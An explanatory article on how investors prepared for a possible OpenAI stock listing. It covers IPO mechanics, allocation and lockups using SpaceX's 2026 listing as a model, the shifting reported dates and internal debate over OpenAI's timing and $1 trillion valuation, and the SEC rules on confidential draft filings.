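# How investors have prepared for an OpenAI IPO

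## What is an IPO, and who buys the shares?

In May 2026, Sen reported for Reuters that large mutual funds and index funds were starting to set aside cash and preparing to sell some of their holdings to buy into the upcoming stock market listings of SpaceX and OpenAI. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic in November. As of December, OpenAI was still private and had moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

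An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Until then, founders, employees and private investors own the company, and an outsider can get a stake only by joining a private funding round or finding a shareholder willing to sell. After the IPO, the shares trade on a stock exchange, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, and the company has to publish its accounts every quarter.

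OpenAI, the San Francisco company run by Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. When it filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June 2026, Semafor noted that it had raised more than $180 billion and was still burning cash. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has done well with corporate customers, had filed its own draft a week earlier (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, also counts as an AI company because it merged in February 2026 with Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X.

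### From the first bank to the first trade

A company planning an IPO first hires underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale. In some deals, the banks buy the shares from the company outright and resell them. Fidelity's *IPO Glossary* calls this a "firm commitment". SpaceX's IPO had 22 underwriters, ten in lead roles and twelve in supporting roles.

The company then writes a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which investors are supposed to use to decide whether to buy shares. It covers the business, the risks, the planned use of the money and, for a company of this size, three years of audited accounts. SEC staff read the draft and send comments, and the company amends it. A company can keep early drafts private by filing confidentially, as OpenAI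 and Anthropic both did.

According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for ordinary investors, SEC staff look for disclosure that is deficient, unclear or in conflict with the rules, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. The company and the others who prepare the documents remain responsible for getting the facts right.

The share price is set late in the IPO process. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, eleven days before trading began, still left the number of shares and the price range blank.

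The company and its banks then hold a roadshow, a round of meetings to market the shares to investors. SpaceX opened its roadshow on 4 June with *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026). By then it had replaced the price range with a single expected price of $135 a share, for about 556 million shares.

During the roadshow, the banks ask their clients how many shares they want and at what price. The answers make up the order book. The banks use it to recommend an offer price, which is what chosen buyers pay for shares before trading starts. The company makes the final decision on the price.

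The company and the banks want slightly different things. A higher price raises more money for the company and usually earns the banks more too, since their fee tends to be a percentage of the money raised. But the banks also have to sell every share, and the clients who buy will be happier if the stock jumps on the first day. A big jump means the company could probably have charged more.

SpaceX confirmed its final price of $135 a share on 11 June, unchanged from a week before, in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declared the registration statement effective the same day, which legally allowed the sale. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June.

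Once trading begins, buyers and sellers in the market set the price, which can be well above or below the offer price. In the first days, the banks may buy shares to keep the price from falling too far below the offer price. The SEC guide warns that the price may drop once this support ends.

The last step is the end of the lockup, an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after the IPO, which founders, employees and early investors usually sign. The SEC's staff give 180 days as typical, and Sen gives 90 to 180. When the lockup expires, a large number of shares can reach the market at once.

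### Ordering, allocation and payment

After investors place their orders and before trading begins, the company and its banks decide how many shares each investor gets. This is called the allocation. In a popular IPO, investors order more shares than are available. RBC Direct Investing, a Canadian broker, warns its customers that they may receive all, part or none of their order.

That gives investors a reason to ask for more than they want. Suppose a fund's managers want 1 million shares and expect the banks to fill about a quarter of each order. If they ask for 1 million, they will probably get 250,000, so they ask for 4 million. Other managers can do the same, and the more of them pad their orders, the smaller the fraction the banks can fill.

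An investor commits to very little by placing an order at this stage. Under the US rules set out in SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), nobody could accept an order or take any part of the purchase price before the registration statement became effective, and an investor could withdraw an order at any time until the seller accepted it. The main restraint on oversized orders is the risk of receiving every share requested. If demand is weak, the fund that wanted 1 million shares may be offered all 4 million it asked for, and its managers must then take them or let down a bank whose goodwill they need for the next IPO. An order book several times larger than the offering is therefore weak evidence of how much cash investors have ready.

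Small investors often face stricter terms. In SpaceX's British offer, people applied for an amount of money instead of a number of shares, could apply only once, and had to pay their broker in advance or let the broker set the money aside. Applications became binding when the offer closed on 10 June. If demand was too high, SpaceX could scale orders down, and brokers would return any unspent money. Investors who asked for more than they wanted, expecting to be scaled back, therefore had to tie up the extra cash until then.

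Large funds pay later, but they have a few days at most between learning their allocation and paying for it. SpaceX set its IPO price on Thursday 11 June, and its shares started trading on Friday. The sale closed on Monday 15 June, when the company issued the shares and received the money, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Ordinary US share sales settle one business day after the trade, so a fund could in principle have sold other stocks on Friday and had the cash on Monday. But selling a very large amount in one day tends to push prices down, which is a decent reason to raise some of the cash beforehand.

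### Who can buy, and who must

Active mutual funds, whose managers choose what to hold, are among the main buyers at the offer price. They can place an order during the roadshow, buy in the market later, or not buy at all. If they want a large position at the offer price, they need to have cash available on a date the company picks, often at short notice.

Hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people, can also get shares at the offer price. Many of them trade over shorter periods. "Flipping", the quick resale of IPO shares, is legal by itself, but banks dislike it and may refuse to allocate shares in the next IPO to a client who has done it.

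Hedge funds can also buy shares in the market before index funds have to. *How Hedge Funds Made Billions From Forced Buying of SpaceX Shares* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they did this in the summer, when SpaceX's early entry into indexes forced index funds to buy $4.3 billion of its stock. The profit of billions claimed in the title looks high for purchases of that size, unless it includes gains from the wider rise in the share price.

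Index funds work to a different calendar. An index fund holds the shares in a published index, in the index's proportions, so it has little reason to buy at the IPO and no real choice once the stock joins the index. The wait depends on the index. As Choe (2026), in *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't*, explained, Nasdaq changed its rules so that some huge companies can enter the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and SpaceX joined on 7 July. The S&P 500 kept its 12-month wait and its requirement that a company be profitable. (Sen had written in May that both indexes were speeding up entry. For the S&P 500 that turned out to be wrong.)

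According to Choe, US index funds have held more money than active funds since 2024, and the gap has grown. A large part of American fund money therefore goes into a new stock weeks or months after the IPO, at the market price that day, rather than on the first day.

Retail investors, meaning individuals who buy for themselves, can request shares at the offer price through a broker that takes part in the deal, or they can buy after trading begins, according to Morgan Stanley's *Understanding IPOs* (2026). Most end up buying after trading begins. Renaissance Capital's *How to Invest in IPOs?* explains that when underwriters expect an IPO to do well, they usually steer the shares to their favorite institutional clients.

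SpaceX was more generous to individual investors than most companies. It ran public offers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Switzerland and seven other European countries. Under SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), all buyers paid the same final price, and European applicants who bid less than $135 could expect to receive no shares. The underwriters also reserved up to 5% of the shares for employees and people chosen by the company's executives.

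Accounts differ on the total share of the offering that went to individuals. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) gives roughly 30%. 董's *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, draws on Bloomberg's reporting and gives up to 20%.

### Where the money goes

In an IPO, a company can sell new shares and receive the money, less fees. Existing holders can also sell some of their shares, in which case they receive the proceeds instead of the company. Most large IPOs consist only of new shares, according to the SEC guide. The cover of the prospectus shows how many shares, if any, come from existing holders.

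All the shares SpaceX sold in its IPO were new. The underwriters had a 30-day option to buy 15% more at the offer price and used it in full, bringing the total to about 639 million shares. SpaceX reported gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion, but at $135 a share the total should be $86.25 billion. The difference is close to the costs the company had expected to pay, so the reported figure may be the proceeds after costs.

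Suppose a company will have 10 billion shares after its IPO and sets the offer price at $100. Its market capitalization, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, is then $1 trillion. It sells 5% of those shares, all newly issued, and every existing shareholder signs a lockup.

| | Shares | Value at the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the IPO (the free float) | 500 million | $50 billion |
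| Locked up | 9.5 billion | $950 billion |
| Total | 10 billion | $1 trillion |

The company raises $50 billion before fees, which investors have to supply in cash. The free float, meaning the shares available for public trading, is 5%. The other shares are not for sale yet, and their $950 billion value is the offer price multiplied by the number of shares, not an amount anyone has paid.

If the stock then opens at $120, the market capitalization rises to $1.2 trillion, based on trading in only one share out of twenty. Investors who got an allocation have a paper gain of $10 billion, while the company still has the $50 billion it raised. A small float can exaggerate moves like this because buyers are competing for few shares.

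If existing shareholders had sold half of the 500 million shares instead, the company would have raised $25 billion and those shareholders would have received the other $25 billion. The float would have been the same size, and buyers would still have paid $50 billion in total.

When the lockup ends, holders of the 9.5 billion locked shares can sell them. If they sell only one in ten, 950 million shares come onto the market, nearly twice as many as in the IPO. If the price holds up, buyers then need more cash than they did on the first day.

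Companies usually sell 15% to 20% of their shares in an IPO, according to 董, while SpaceX sold less than 5%. Selling the usual proportion would be hard for a company worth $1 trillion, because even 15% would be $150 billion, far more than SpaceX raised. Very large companies therefore tend to sell a small percentage first and let the rest reach the market over the following months. PitchBook put SpaceX's initial float at 4.2% and expected the supply of tradable shares to matter more to the stock than earnings for the first 18 months, well beyond the usual 180-day lockup.

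## When will OpenAI go public, and why has the date moved?

The first half of 2027 is still the best estimate for OpenAI's IPO, but it relies on unnamed sources. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) attributes the date to a Financial Times report of 1 December 2026, which cited six people familiar with the company's fundraising. EconoTimes stated the date as fact without citing a source. OpenAI has not announced a date.

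In October 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was telling associates that the company aimed to list in 2027. People began to expect a 2026 listing only later, roughly from January to June. Headlines called the move back to 2027 a postponement, but it also needs explaining why anyone expected 2026.

### From 2027 to 2026 and back

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI might list as early as 2027. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) then cited three people familiar with the matter, who said that an IPO could value the company at up to $1 trillion and that early talks had covered raising $60 billion or more. Some of them thought OpenAI might file in the second half of 2026. Friar's target was 2027, while some advisers predicted late 2026. A spokesperson said that an IPO was "not our focus". In a livestream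 that week, Altman had called it "the most likely path for us" given how much money the company would need.

Altman stayed vague for the rest of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in early November that he had said on a podcast that there was no specific plan. In December he told the Big Technology Podcast that he was "0%" excited to run a public company, and Fortune (2025) noted that he did not know whether OpenAI would list in 2026. Six weeks later, Fortune (2026) discussed a report that OpenAI might bring the IPO forward to 2026.

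The 2026 date became firmer on 20 May, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI could file confidentially as early as that Friday and list in September, though its sources cautioned that the time frame could change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mega IPOs on the way* (2026). Three other news organizations published similar stories the same day. Reuters's *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing* (Wang, 2026) relied on one source, and the New York Times's *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public* (Isaac and Metz) relied on two. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) cited one source, who expected a debut "sometime in the fall". The four reports may share sources, so they are weaker confirmation than they look. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the plan, and told Bloomberg that it regularly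 evaluates "a range of strategic options".

On 8 June, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had "recently submitted" the draft, and said it was disclosing this only because it expected a leak. It had not decided when to go public. "It may be a while", the company wrote, because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but filing now kept open the option of going public sooner.

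That wording is odd for an IPO notice because OpenAI volunteered a reason to wait. In its 1 June statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026), Anthropic said only that a listing would follow the SEC's review and depend on market conditions and other factors.

Around the same time, Altman told staff on Slack that he expected an IPO "within the next year", according to a story by the tech news site The Information, cited in Stocktwits' *OpenAI IPO*. Then on 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, citing three people involved in the deliberations.

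Friar told employees at a company meeting on Wednesday 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, wrote that this put the timing on the record. That slightly overstates it, because CNBC got her words from two unnamed people.

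In September, Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On 4 November, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed the company would be ready in 2027. Asked whether it could list that year, he said yes (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). His answer is firmer evidence than the August leak because he spoke publicly under his own name, but he did not commit OpenAI to listing in 2027.

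| When | Timing given | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2027, perhaps late 2026 | Unnamed sources (three people, Reuters) |
| December 2025 | Unsure about 2026 | Named executive (Altman, in public) |
| 20 May 2026 | As early as September 2026 | Unnamed sources (one person, Wang) |
| 8 June 2026 | Undecided, "may be a while" | Company statement |
| June 2026 | "Within the next year" | Named executive (Altman to staff, leaked) |
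| 25 June 2026 | Leaning towards 2027 | Unnamed sources (three people, New York Times) |
| 19 August 2026 | 2027 or sooner | Named executive (Friar to staff, leaked) |
| September 2026 | Not now | Named executive (Altman, quoted by Dina) |
| 4 November 2026 | Ready in 2027 | Named executive (Brockman, in public) |
| 1 December 2026 | First half of 2027 | Unnamed sources (six people, Financial Times) |

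The September 2026 date came entirely from unnamed sources. The closest a named executive came to giving it was in August, when Friar said "or sooner", but by then a September listing was nearly impossible. The sources in May were right about the filing, which OpenAI announced 19 days later, and they may also have been right about the plan at the time. But investors who set aside cash for a September deal were relying on those sources, because OpenAI had never given them that date.

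### When did OpenAI file?

Two dates circulate for the confidential filing, 22 May and 8 June. Neither has good support as the day OpenAI submitted the draft.

The 22 May date began as a forecast. Bloomberg's source said on Wednesday 20 May that OpenAI might file "as soon as Friday", and Bloomberg added that the exact timing was uncertain. The New York Times reported that the timing of any filing was still in flux and that OpenAI was watching the stock market closely, according to ANI's *OpenAI-makers of ChatGPT, preparing to file for an IPO in coming weeks* (2026). Other sites left out these cautions when they rewrote the story. Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO within days (Report)* changed "Friday" to "Friday (May 22)", which was harmless but gave the rumor a calendar date. Kotak Neo's *OpenAI IPO Speculation Intensifies As Confidential Filing May Happen* (2026),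 from an Indian broker, put 22 May in its headline. When the broker updated the page on 28 May, it still said that OpenAI might file on 22 May. A writer who dropped the "may" would turn this forecast into a claim that OpenAI had filed that day.

Some coverage of OpenAI's 8 June announcement also changed its wording. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently submitted" the paperwork, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) wrote that the company "today filed". The article also replaced "a while" with "a few months" before continuing with a direct quotation from OpenAI, which made a fairly open-ended warning sound like a short wait. Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI said on Monday that it had filed.

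OpenAI must have submitted the draft by 8 June. If sources were correct on 20 May that it was still preparing, it submitted the draft between those two dates. 22 May is therefore possible, but no company statement or later report supports that date. The exact day should become known when OpenAI publishes its S-1, because the earlier drafts become public too.

### Friar, Altman and the $1 trillion floor

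Several reports say OpenAI's leaders disagreed about when to list. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*, citing Gizmodo, reports that Friar wanted to wait until 2027 and Altman wanted to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. Other accounts say Altman was aiming for September. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Is Laying Groundwork For A $1 Trillion September IPO*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, reports that he was also pushing to list before Anthropic.

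The fullest account of Friar's side comes from Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the private-market data firm PitchBook. In *OpenAI*, a note dated 13 July, Rolfes (2026) writes that by spring Friar was arguing that OpenAI needed more time because of the scale of its spending commitments and the burden of reporting as a public company.

Rolfes describes this as an eight-month argument that began in October 2025, but there is little evidence of one in the early months. Reuters reported that October that Friar had told associates the company was aiming for 2027, with no mention of Altman opposing the plan. His public comments that autumn suggest he was in no hurry. Evidence of a quarrel appears only in the spring.

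On 27 April both executives denied a related dispute in a joint statement, calling reports of friction over spending on computing power "ridiculous". In an earlier PitchBook note, also titled *OpenAI* and published on 28 April, Rolfes (2026) argued that when a chief executive and a finance chief feel compelled to deny a report in such terms, it is usually close to accurate. This is a bad argument, because if a denial counts as confirmation, it is hard to see what they could have said to count against the story. The better evidence is that several news organizations, with sources inside the talks, kept describing the same two positions.

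In June, advisers gave OpenAI's executives two options, according to Reuters' summary of the New York Times story. The company could wait until 2027 and go public at $1 trillion, or list sooner at a lower valuation. Altman replied that any change to the trillion-dollar figure was a non-starter.

If Altman would accept no less than a $1 trillion valuation, and advisers did not think the market would support it in 2026, the IPO had to wait. The delay also fit the timing Friar wanted. Lawyers and bankers had been preparing for a listing as early as the fall, according to Quartz (2026).

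Altman's $1 trillion target was about 17% above the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round three months earlier, in March 2026. That increase doesn't look unreasonable for a company growing this fast. Quartz reports a larger gap of nearly $270 billion because it uses OpenAI's $730 billion valuation from before investors put in $122 billion in that round. The $852 billion figure, which most other sources use, is the fairer comparison because it includes that cash, which now belongs to the company.

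### Which explanation fits?

Advisers cited market volatility as the reason. Technology stocks were swinging, and SpaceX had lost about a third of its peak value within two weeks of its debut, though it still traded above its offer price. Rolfes writes that this settled the disagreement between Altman and Friar.

Market volatility after SpaceX's listing may well have contributed to OpenAI's delay, but it cannot have caused the initial hesitation. OpenAI wrote "it may be a while" on 8 June, four days before SpaceX began trading. Investors had been selling technology stocks the week before, so worry about the wider market could have played a part even then. Two weeks of bad trading are also a poor reason to postpone a listing until the following year when the company has kept the option of moving quickly. Anthropic listed in November, so volatility did not close the market to AI companies.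 It can explain OpenAI's delay only in combination with something particular to OpenAI.

Concern about retail demand might explain the delay. Advisers told the company that volatile markets could dampen individual investors' enthusiasm, according to PYMNTS. Individuals matter in a deal this large. SpaceX placed between 20% and 30% of its offering with them, and the same share of a $60 billion sale would be $12 billion to $18 billion. Rolfes ranks retail demand first among the causes, ahead of volatility. He worries less about whether people would buy on the first day than whether they would still be holding two weeks later. The worry is sensible, but the only direct support for it is the advisers' opinion, as told to a newspaper.

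Rolfes thinks OpenAI also wanted to avoid a comparison with Anthropic. A prospectus published in the fall would have shown OpenAI's 2025 accounts, with an operating loss near $21 billion according to leaked figures, just as Anthropic was expecting its first operating profit. By waiting, OpenAI could show its 2026 results instead.

The same fear is also a reason to hurry. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, said in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* that the company that goes first "gets to define 'the playing field'", including which measures of success investors look at. The company that goes second can learn from the first one's problems. Altman reportedly wants to list before Anthropic, which fits the argument for going first. OpenAI's results have also compared poorly with Anthropic's during the wait so far. Its operating loss for the third quarter was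 about $13.5 billion, according to the Financial Times, against $567 million at Anthropic. A 2027 prospectus would have to include that quarter.

Unsettled spending plans fit the dates better. Reports from the fall of 2025 put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion. In February the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. In April Rolfes still counted $1.15 trillion of obligations to suppliers. These numbers cover different periods and probably different things, and an outsider cannot reconcile them. OpenAI would have to reconcile them in a prospectus and specify which contracts it must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity.

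Friar reportedly made this argument in the spring, before SpaceX had listed and before OpenAI had filed. It also implies a delay of several quarters, which is about what happened. It is the strongest of the explanations for why 2027 was attractive.

OpenAI could delay its IPO because it had no immediate need for the money. It had raised $122 billion in March, and Friar told staff in August that this gave it flexibility on timing. It also planned a tender offer that would let employees sell shares at the $852 billion valuation without an IPO. Rolfes wrote in July that "nothing forces the calendar", but he told Morningstar the same month that OpenAI was "under capital pressure today" and needed public markets to support its spending. His April note, subtitled "The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait", had nevertheless predicted a delay. Both views may be partly right, since OpenAI had enough money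 for a while but no obvious private source for what it would need later. By September it was seeking up to $30 billion more in a funding round that it pitched as a bridge to an IPO, so it had less financial room to wait than it had seemed to have in June.

Altman gave staff a different reason. He wrote that progress on self-improving AI might delay the IPO because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways", and a company might be better off private while that happened. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* treats this as a flattering way to present weak numbers. The reason matches the June announcement, though, and a chief executive who expects to make drastic decisions might sincerely prefer not to explain them to shareholders every quarter. But if AI progress is a reason to stay private in 2026, it will probably still be one in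 2027, so it doesn't suggest when the delay would end.

Most likely, Friar had her reasons for a 2027 IPO by the spring, but Altman overrode them for a time, partly to go public before Anthropic. Investors then probably weren't willing to pay the price his plan needed.

### Was demand too weak at $1 trillion?

Rolfes goes further and concludes from the delay that OpenAI's own management thought buyers would not pay for shares at a $1 trillion valuation. A private company negotiates its valuation with a few investors, and nobody has to find buyers for tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares at that price. He therefore argues that OpenAI's choice in June to wait was the closest thing yet to a real test of its valuation, since a company that believed it could sell at $1 trillion would have done so.

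This inference is reasonable, within limits, and has outside support. David Yakobovitch, whose firm DataPower Capital owns OpenAI shares and would gain from a high price, told Morningstar that the $1 trillion valuation was "probably the toughest pill to swallow right now".

The advisers' caution does not imply a market price at or below the $852 billion of the last private round, as Rolfes claims. A price of $950 billion would also have been below Altman's floor, and would have given the investors who bought in March a decent gain. The choice also wasn't much like a real order book, since no fund placed an order. It reflected the opinion of some advisers about a sale several months away, and advisers have their own reasons to be careful, since a flop would embarrass the banks as well as the company.

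Rolfes's April note is a bigger problem for his reading. On 28 April, when the press still expected a listing in 2026, he called that unrealistic and forecast mid- to late 2027. He argued that investors would need several more quarters of results to judge whether OpenAI could pay for its commitments, or even whether it was ready to go public. It was a good forecast, and his argument for it did not involve SpaceX or a price floor. In July, however, he wrote that the constraint "was never about readiness". If he was right in April, a delay to 2027 was coming anyway, and investors can learn much less about demand from the June decision than he says.

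OpenAI could have had good reason to wait even if it had no weakness to hide. Rolfes names two things it could hope to show by 2027: revenue from businesses catching up with revenue from consumers, and advertising and shopping growing from trials into real businesses. The first seems to have happened. Business customers supplied more than 40% of revenue in the spring, and in November Brockman said that they accounted for the bulk of it. But Rolfes objects that AI companies have no special talent for timing the stock market. If conditions are poor at the start of 2027, OpenAI will face the same choice again after another year of heavy spending.

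If OpenAI sold $60 billion of new shares, the buyers would own 6% of the company at a market capitalization of $1 trillion, or about 7% at $852 billion. Waiting for the higher valuation would therefore save the existing owners roughly one percentage point, worth about $10 billion. That is small for a company that had talked of spending hundreds of billions, and hard to justify as the only reason for a delay of six months or more. Altman may have cared more about the valuation itself. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a listing much below $1 trillion would have valued OpenAI below its younger rival.

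Anthropic, by contrast, went ahead with its IPO at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below early expectations of $2 trillion, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. It now has the money it raised and a public share price.

OpenAI's position has become more awkward since June, when Altman was holding out for a listing at $1 trillion or more. In the autumn it sought private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but by early November it had raised about $11 billion, well short of its target. Some investors were willing to pay more than Altman's minimum, but too few to fill even a fairly small round. If OpenAI now listed at $1 trillion, those investors would have a paper loss of about a fifth.

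## What does a confidential filing start, and what does it keep hidden?

OpenAI can hold out for a better price partly because its confidential filing committed it to little. Nobody has to sign a draft S-1, the auditors don't have to consent to its use, and the company pays no registration fee until it files publicly, according to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a list of staff answers to questions. SEC staff treat a confidential filing as a submission, not a legal filing, so the legal limits on what a company may tell investors before it files still apply to OpenAI.

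### From draft to public S-1

The company sends its draft through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system. The draft should be substantially complete, but the company can leave out financial statements that it reasonably expects not to need by the time it files publicly. It can also leave its underwriters' names out of the first draft, which SEC staff began allowing in March 2025, according to the law firm WSGR.

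SEC staff then comment by letter and the company amends its draft, all out of public view. If the company gives up on the IPO at this stage, it never has to publish the drafts.

If the company goes ahead, it files the S-1 publicly, this time with signatures, signed audit reports, exhibits and the filing fee. It must also publish the first draft and every amended one, so readers can see what changed. The S-1 that Anthropic (2026) filed publicly on 26 October still lacked a price range and a number of shares, as did SpaceX's.

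SEC staff release their comment letters, with the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration statement becomes effective. SpaceX's became effective on 11 June, so its letters could appear in mid-July at the earliest. By then SpaceX had already joined the Nasdaq-100, and funds that track the index had bought its shares before the staff's questions were public.

### How much warning will investors get?

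A company must publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow starts. If it holds no roadshow, it must publish them at least 15 days before the registration statement becomes effective.

The rule sets no minimum length for the roadshow, so in theory OpenAI could list little more than two weeks after filing a public S-1, but a sale of tens of billions of dollars needs some days of meetings. SpaceX is a good guide to the realistic minimum because it filed publicly on 20 May and opened its roadshow 15 days later, the shortest wait allowed. The last column of the table applies SpaceX's timetable to a hypothetical public filing by OpenAI on Wednesday 6 January 2027.

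| Step | SpaceX, 2026 | Days after public filing | OpenAI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public S-1 | 20 May | 0 | 6 January |
| Roadshow opens | 4 June | 15 | 21 January |
| Offer price set | 11 June | 22 | 28 January |
| First trade | 12 June | 23 | 29 January |
| Sale closes, payment due | 15 June | 26 | 1 February |

Investors should therefore get about three weeks' public warning before OpenAI's shares trade, and a few days more before they have to pay. To list in the first half of 2027, OpenAI has to publish its S-1 by about 7 June, unless it moves faster than SpaceX did. A fund manager who sees no public S-1 can be fairly sure that a listing is at least two weeks away, even if newspapers report an earlier date.

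This also means nobody had to raise cash in May 2026 for a September IPO. A fund could have waited for the public S-1 and still had more than three weeks to sell other stocks. Starting earlier makes sense mainly for a fund with so much to sell that it has to go slowly.

### Seven weeks at SpaceX, 21 at Anthropic

No rule limits how long a company can stay in the confidential stage. SpaceX spent about seven weeks there. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) dates the confidential filing to 1 April, 49 days before the public one, while Renaissance Capital dates it to 30 March, 51 days before. The earlier date looks more likely because Bloomberg's *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) reported on 1 April that SpaceX had already filed. That may just be the day the news came out.

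Anthropic took three times as long, filing publicly 147 days after it submitted its draft on 1 June. Its roadshow could not start before 10 November, and it listed later that month.

OpenAI had submitted its draft by 8 June, so by 5 December it had spent at least 180 days in the confidential stage. That is longer than either of the others, but it isn't evidence of trouble with the SEC. The interval includes the time SEC staff take to comment, the time the company takes to answer, and any time it then chooses to wait. Outsiders can't tell how long each part took until the drafts and letters are public. The reported argument about price and timing is enough to explain a long wait. A draft from June cannot contain results for the second half of the year, so OpenAI will have to amend it before filing publicly.

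### A staff policy, not a legal right

Companies once had to file even the first draft of their registration statement publicly. Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025) explains that this filing revealed their plan to go public.

In 2012, the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act let companies submit draft registration statements confidentially, but only if they were "emerging growth companies". They had to publish the drafts at least 21 days before the roadshow, according to Posner's *SEC Posts FAQs re Confidential Submission of Registration Statements*. Congress cut this period to 15 days in 2015. To qualify, a company needed annual revenue below a ceiling. OpenAI's revenue is many times the $1.07 billion ceiling in place when the SEC issued *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019).

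OpenAI could file confidentially only because SEC staff opened confidential review to companies of every size in July 2017. *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) requires a company using this process to promise in a cover letter that it will publish everything at least 15 days before its roadshow. The staff reserved the right to limit or end the arrangement. For OpenAI, the 15-day rule is therefore a condition of a staff policy, which is easier to change than a statute.

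The staff policy also gives drafts less protection from disclosure than the JOBS Act does. Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog, explains that under Section 6(e)(2) of the Securities Act, which the JOBS Act added, nobody can compel the SEC to disclose an emerging growth company's draft. OpenAI's draft lacks that protection. Anyone, including a competitor, can request it from the SEC under the Freedom of Information Act.

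The law firm KMK Law warns that such drafts are "likely subject to discovery". That sounds too strong, because the Act exempts confidential commercial information and SEC staff have said they will keep drafts confidential as far as the law allows. A company can also request confidential treatment under SEC Rule 83 and mark every page of the draft accordingly, which lets it argue against release if someone asks for the document. OpenAI's lawyers would have had little reason not to make this request.

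OpenAI also doesn't get the other concessions that the JOBS Act gave to smaller companies, so its public S-1 will have to meet the full disclosure standard. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, noted that the 2017 change did not let larger companies disclose less about executives' pay or skip having an auditor check their internal financial controls.

The staff widened the policy again in March 2025, and part of that change could matter more to investors after OpenAI lists than before. A public company can now submit a draft for a later share sale confidentially, however long ago it went public. It doesn't have to publish the documents until two business days before the registration statement becomes effective. If the staff have comments, the company must answer them in public, which would give investors some more warning. But investors could get only two business days' notice of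 OpenAI's next large share sale after the IPO, compared with three weeks for the IPO itself.

### Did the rules change in 2026?

The SEC proposed several rule changes in May 2026 under its chair, Paul Atkins, whose slogan is "Make IPOs Great Again". The law firm WilmerHale (2026) lists proposals to let companies report results twice a year instead of every quarter, simplify how the SEC classifies companies by size, reform the rules for registered share sales, and formally rescind the SEC's climate disclosure rules. None of these appears to change the 15-day rule, and the SEC does not seem to have adopted any of them yet.

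Two proposed reforms could affect OpenAI's future shareholders. With half-yearly reports, they might wait six months for results from a company whose losses can change by billions of dollars in a quarter. The reform of share sales would open shelf registration to nearly every US public company, according to Dunshee (2026), a writer for the law firm Cooley. Shelf registration lets a company register shares in advance and sell them in portions when it likes. A newly listed company with OpenAI's need for money would probably use it.

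The proposal on company size would also extend nearly all of the disclosure concessions for emerging growth companies to more companies, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework*. It would replace five overlapping filer categories with two, and "large accelerated filers" would have the fullest duties.

### What OpenAI may say, and to whom

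Section 5(c) of the Securities Act prohibits any offer of shares, written or oral, before a company files a registration statement. The law defines an offer as any attempt to sell a security or to get someone to offer to buy it. A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing, so the ban still covers OpenAI.

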